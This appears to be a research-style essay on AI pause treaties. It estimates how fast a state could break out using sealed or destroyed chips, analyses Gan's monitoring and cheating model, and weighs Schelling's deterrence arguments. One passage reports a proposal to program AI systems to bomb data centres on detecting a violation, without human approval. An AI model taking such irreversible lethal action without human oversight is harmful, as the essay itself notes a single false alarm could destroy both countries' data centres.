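The state also keeps any models it trained. A trillion-parameter model fits on a single drive, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, argues that existing models help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than the fifth before it. By contrast, having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't make it faster to enrich the other half.

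Better algorithms also persist between breakouts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithmic progress as partly a by-product of investment in compute. If this is right, a few months of experiments on a million chips would leave the state with methods it could use in its next breakout. Under Plan A, the stock of unused methods would grow even while everyone complied, because companies would publish their algorithms and regulators would ban the dangerous ones. Forethought therefore expects that a state breaking the deal could gain an advantage almost at once by using all the banned algorithms.

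The first breach does leave the state with some lasting disadvantages. Other governments now know which halls to watch, and suppliers may refuse to deal with the state again.

If the parties destroy the chips after the first breach, the state keeps all of this except the chips. It may also have more factories by then. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, so one started during the first breakout might open during the next pause, unless the treaty stops the work. But even with a bigger industry, a much bigger breakout would still be slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to lead times.

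### A two-round example

Suppose a state has the reference stock of a million H100-equivalents sealed in a warehouse. It breaks the seals and has the first 100,000 in use for training after two months and the whole stock after six, which is within the range estimated earlier. It then agrees to comply again, having done about 23 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times Grok 4's training run (own calculation, at 40% utilisation). After two years of compliance, it breaks out again.

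The table shows how much training compute, in units of 10^26 FLOP, the state gets in the first six months of the second breakout, and how long it takes to match the first round's total. The first row uses the fastest estimate for racks left in place, because the staff have practised. The rows for destroyed chips use the replacement times given earlier. Every row assumes that the powered hall and the network survive (own calculation).

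| What happened to the chips after the first breach | Compute in six months | Time to equal the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed again in the hall where they ran | 58 | 2.6 months |
| Returned to the warehouse, restart twice as fast as before | 43 | 4.1 months |
| Returned to the warehouse, restart no faster | 23 | 6 months |
| Destroyed, factories running: United States and allies | 11 to 48 | 3.6 to 7.5 months |
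| Destroyed, factories running: China alone | 0.6 to 2 | 13 to 22 months |
| Destroyed, factories running: China alone, with output doubled | 1 to 4 | 10 to 17 months |
| Destroyed, factories idle: United States and allies | 0 | 9 months or more |
| Destroyed, factories idle: China alone | 0 | 19 months or more |

The worst response to a breach would be to seal the racks where they stand, because the state will already have installed them. Trucking them back to the warehouse adds between one and a half and three and a half months to the next breakout. If the United States is the offender and the factories are running, destroying its chips adds little more than that. If China is the offender, destruction adds at least half a year, even if Huawei has doubled its output in the meantime.

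These times measure only raw computing and leave out what the state learned. If training methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year during the two years of compliance, a state whose racks were still in the hall could repeat the first round's results in about six weeks (own calculation).

### Incentives after a first breach

Whether a state gains from a breach depends on the terms on which it can rejoin the agreement. If it only has to seal its chips again, it has completed several frontier-scale training runs in exchange for some months of sanctions. Its next government and every other member will know this.

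*AI breakout time* proposes two ways to offset such gains. The parties could destroy the weights of the most capable models, and they could lower the number of chips anyone may hold whenever the frontier advances. It suggests, as an illustration, that a pause that permits a newer model and N chips might be about as safe as one that permits an older model and 2N chips. In the two-round example, destroying half the stock and sealing the rest in the hall would lengthen the second breakout from 2.6 months to 4.8 (own calculation).

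Lowering the chip limit looks better than deleting weights, because inspectors can count chips but can't confirm that nobody kept a copy of a model. Deleting weights also can't set anyone back further than the best models that are free to download, which are only six to eight months behind the leaders by the post's estimate.

The post's target is a breakout time of two to three years, so that the true figure is at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. This is the time needed to reach dangerous abilities, not a fixed amount of compute, so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. But a sealed stockpile that can repeat a large breakout within months leaves little room for error.

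A treaty also needs penalties of different sizes. One critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A gives governments no way to settle disputes short of destroying each other's data centres. If that were the only punishment available, governments would probably let a small first breach pass. They could instead begin by moving the racks to a warehouse, then remove the power equipment, and destroy chips only after a worse breach. Forethought suggests programming AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat much more believable, but a single false alarm could destroy both countries' data centres.

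Returning to the agreement is harder if the rival has opened its own sealed stockpile in response. Both sides then have a million chips running, and neither wants to switch its chips off first. They could seal their chips in equal batches, say 100,000 at a time, but the state that started earlier would still have the better models.

### How Gan's clock works

The formula for the response window, w = T − ℓ, comes from Gan's model of a pause between a leader and a follower. T is the time a cheating follower needs to catch up, and ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart. Gan also uses the model to work out how long such an agreement can last.

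The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader:

speed = own research + δ × gap

In Gan's example, copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. When the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding compute during the pause, doubling it every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that waits before cheating starts with more compute and catches up faster. By month 24, its catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

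The next part is about temptation. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that a cheat escapes notice for the whole window is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which works out as

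m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring that produces m findings per month on average costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That limits m to about 0.056, or one finding every 18 months. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth.

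| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable window | Last workable month if the leader can restart at once | Last workable month if restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | Never workable | Never workable |

Countries can also extend the agreement by making it more valuable. Gan finds that if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the baseline date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

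At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating in this model would catch only 32% of attempts in time. That is enough to make cheating not worthwhile under Gan's payoffs, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks one successful breakout could be fatal.

The dates also depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, including the values that countries place on survival and control, which no evidence guides. Gan fixes the leader's own breakout window at 12 months and treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the leader in the same simulation still reaches the final level of ability first. The game covers a single round, and a breakout that inspectors discover too late can't be reversed. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because countries that expect to deal with each other again have more to lose. The model can't show whether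 that would still be true after one of them had cheated. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it appeared in every variant Gan tried that had a window to begin with.

### What sealing or destroying chips would do to the clock

Gan doesn't model sealed or destroyed chips, so this part is inference from the equations.

Gan's clock runs because compute grows, so it stops if the parties close the factories and either seal or destroy the surplus. Sealing a million chips has little effect on it if they go on building data centres, as in Plan A. Better training methods could also keep the clock running. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a fixed stock of chips becomes twice as useful every 7.6 months, nearly as fast as the growth Gan assumes. At a factor of 1.5, doubling takes about 20 months (own calculation).

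Having fewer chips lengthens the catch-up time, though less than proportionally. Take a follower that copies nothing, is six months behind, and has a fixed amount of compute. Adapting Gan's equation for this case gives

T = (1 − e^(−6γ)) / (γ × √s)

where γ is ln 2 / 12 and s is the follower's compute as a share of what the leader had when the pause began. With equal compute, the follower needs 5.1 months. With a tenth as much it needs 16 months, and with a hundredth it needs 51 (own calculation). Destroying 90% of the chips therefore triples the catch-up time.

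Slow storage is more complicated because restart time appears on both sides of the formula. Suppose both countries keep all their chips in warehouses and need six months to restart them. The cheat then takes 11.1 months to catch up, but the victim also needs six months to restart, which leaves a window of 5.1 months, the same as with no restart delay. If the victim instead responds with sabotage or a strike that takes five weeks to arrange, the window is almost ten months (own calculation). Slow-to-restart storage therefore helps governments if they intend to stop a cheat, but not if they intend to race it.

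Destruction has the same effect when both sides can rebuild equally fast, but the United States and China can't. With factories running, the United States and its allies could replace the reference stock within months, while China alone would need years. If China cheated, the United States would have plenty of time to rebuild and stay ahead. If the United States cheated, it would overtake China long before China could rebuild. Gan's condition has to hold for both countries, so equal destruction fails unless the factories close too or China has some other way to respond.

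### If the deal is about as likely to fail as to last

The AI Futures Project, which devotes a supplement to *AI 2040* to "Deal Decline", estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman, or about 6% a year. If governments restored the deal immediately after each collapse and the risk stayed the same, the chance of at least two collapses would be 14% in ten years and 38% in 20 (own calculation). The estimate is a judgement about Plan A, in which compute keeps growing, so it may not fit a treaty that reduces compute.

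With odds like these, it matters what a state would have on the day the deal failed. The odds favour destruction unless it makes failure much more likely. If destroying the chips made a disaster after a collapse a quarter less likely, destruction would be the safer choice unless it raised the chance of collapse from 48% to more than 64% (own calculation). Nobody knows how large either effect would be, but people who defend storage because it keeps governments in the deal are claiming that destruction would raise the chance of collapse by about that much.

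If the risk of collapse is a steady 6% a year, the deal has a 72% chance of surviving its first five years. By then, if factories have kept running, new chips with the same computing power would cost a fraction of what the stored ones did, so governments would lose much less by destroying an old reserve than a new one. The old reserve would also be at least as dangerous if training methods had improved. The parties could agree at the start to seal the chips and destroy them on a fixed date.

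### Would destruction start a race to rebuild?

The best-known argument against complete disarmament comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. In a passage quoted by First Things (2009), he imagines that the nuclear powers have given up their weapons but keep plans to rebuild them at a moment's notice. In any crisis, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding, and "the urge to preempt would dominate". By the same reasoning, states that had destroyed their chips would watch each other's factories nervously, while states with matched reserves of chips could stay calm.

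In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replies that Schelling overestimates what a few nuclear weapons can achieve. Great powers would disarm only if they had stopped believing that a small arsenal wins wars, and they would have set up a swift conventional response to any violation. They would also weigh the drawbacks before rearming.

The point about enforcement applies equally to chips, but the other point may not. States might destroy their chips precisely because they think superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, in which case they would still be tempted to build it first. They would be much less tempted if they thought nobody could control it, but Gan's model shows a drawback of such fear. When Gan replaces the risks chosen for the game with the higher ones from the paper's own simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather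 keep waiting than restart. Its threat to race is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower until safety research has made racing less dangerous. At the baseline cost, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Reserves have made crises worse before. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) quotes Schelling's account of 1914, when army reserves and railways let the European powers mobilise quickly. Mobilisation was hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun, and the steps for preparing to fight were hard to tell apart from those for starting a war. Sealed chips have the same problem, since a government that unseals its reserve as a precaution looks the same as one that is breaking out.

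Matching the reserves doesn't remove the fear either. In Gan's model, countries that are more alike have less time to respond. If the follower matches the leader's compute but trails by six months, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up when the pause begins, compared with 12 in the main example. Deterring it also requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement between the two is possible at the baseline cost, but one could at least begin at half that cost.

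Friedman adds that valuable hardware in a vulnerable place gives its owner a reason to use it before losing it. Friedman is criticising Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada, but the point also applies to a warehouse of sealed chips whose location every rival knows. A government that expected an air strike might unseal its chips just to scatter them. Destroying the chips removes that target, though the factories that could replace them would still be targets.

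How much a state gains by moving first should matter most in a crisis. With a million sealed chips on each side, a 60-day head start gives a lead of 21 × 10^26 FLOP, or about four training runs of Grok 4's size. If both states had destroyed their chips and were bringing replacements into use steadily over a year, the same head start would give a lead of only 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP when the rival's first chips came into use. That lead would take another year to grow to 21 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculation).

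Schelling's worry is therefore a reason to restrict the factories as well as the chips, so that rebuilding is slow and a head start takes longer to become an advantage. It is a weak argument for large matched reserves, where moving first gives an advantage within weeks. All of this reasoning comes from nuclear strategy and one model with invented payoffs. Larsen lists agreements limiting countries' GPU stocks among the plans that still need a detailed scenario, and such a scenario would be a good way to test how governments behave after the first breach.
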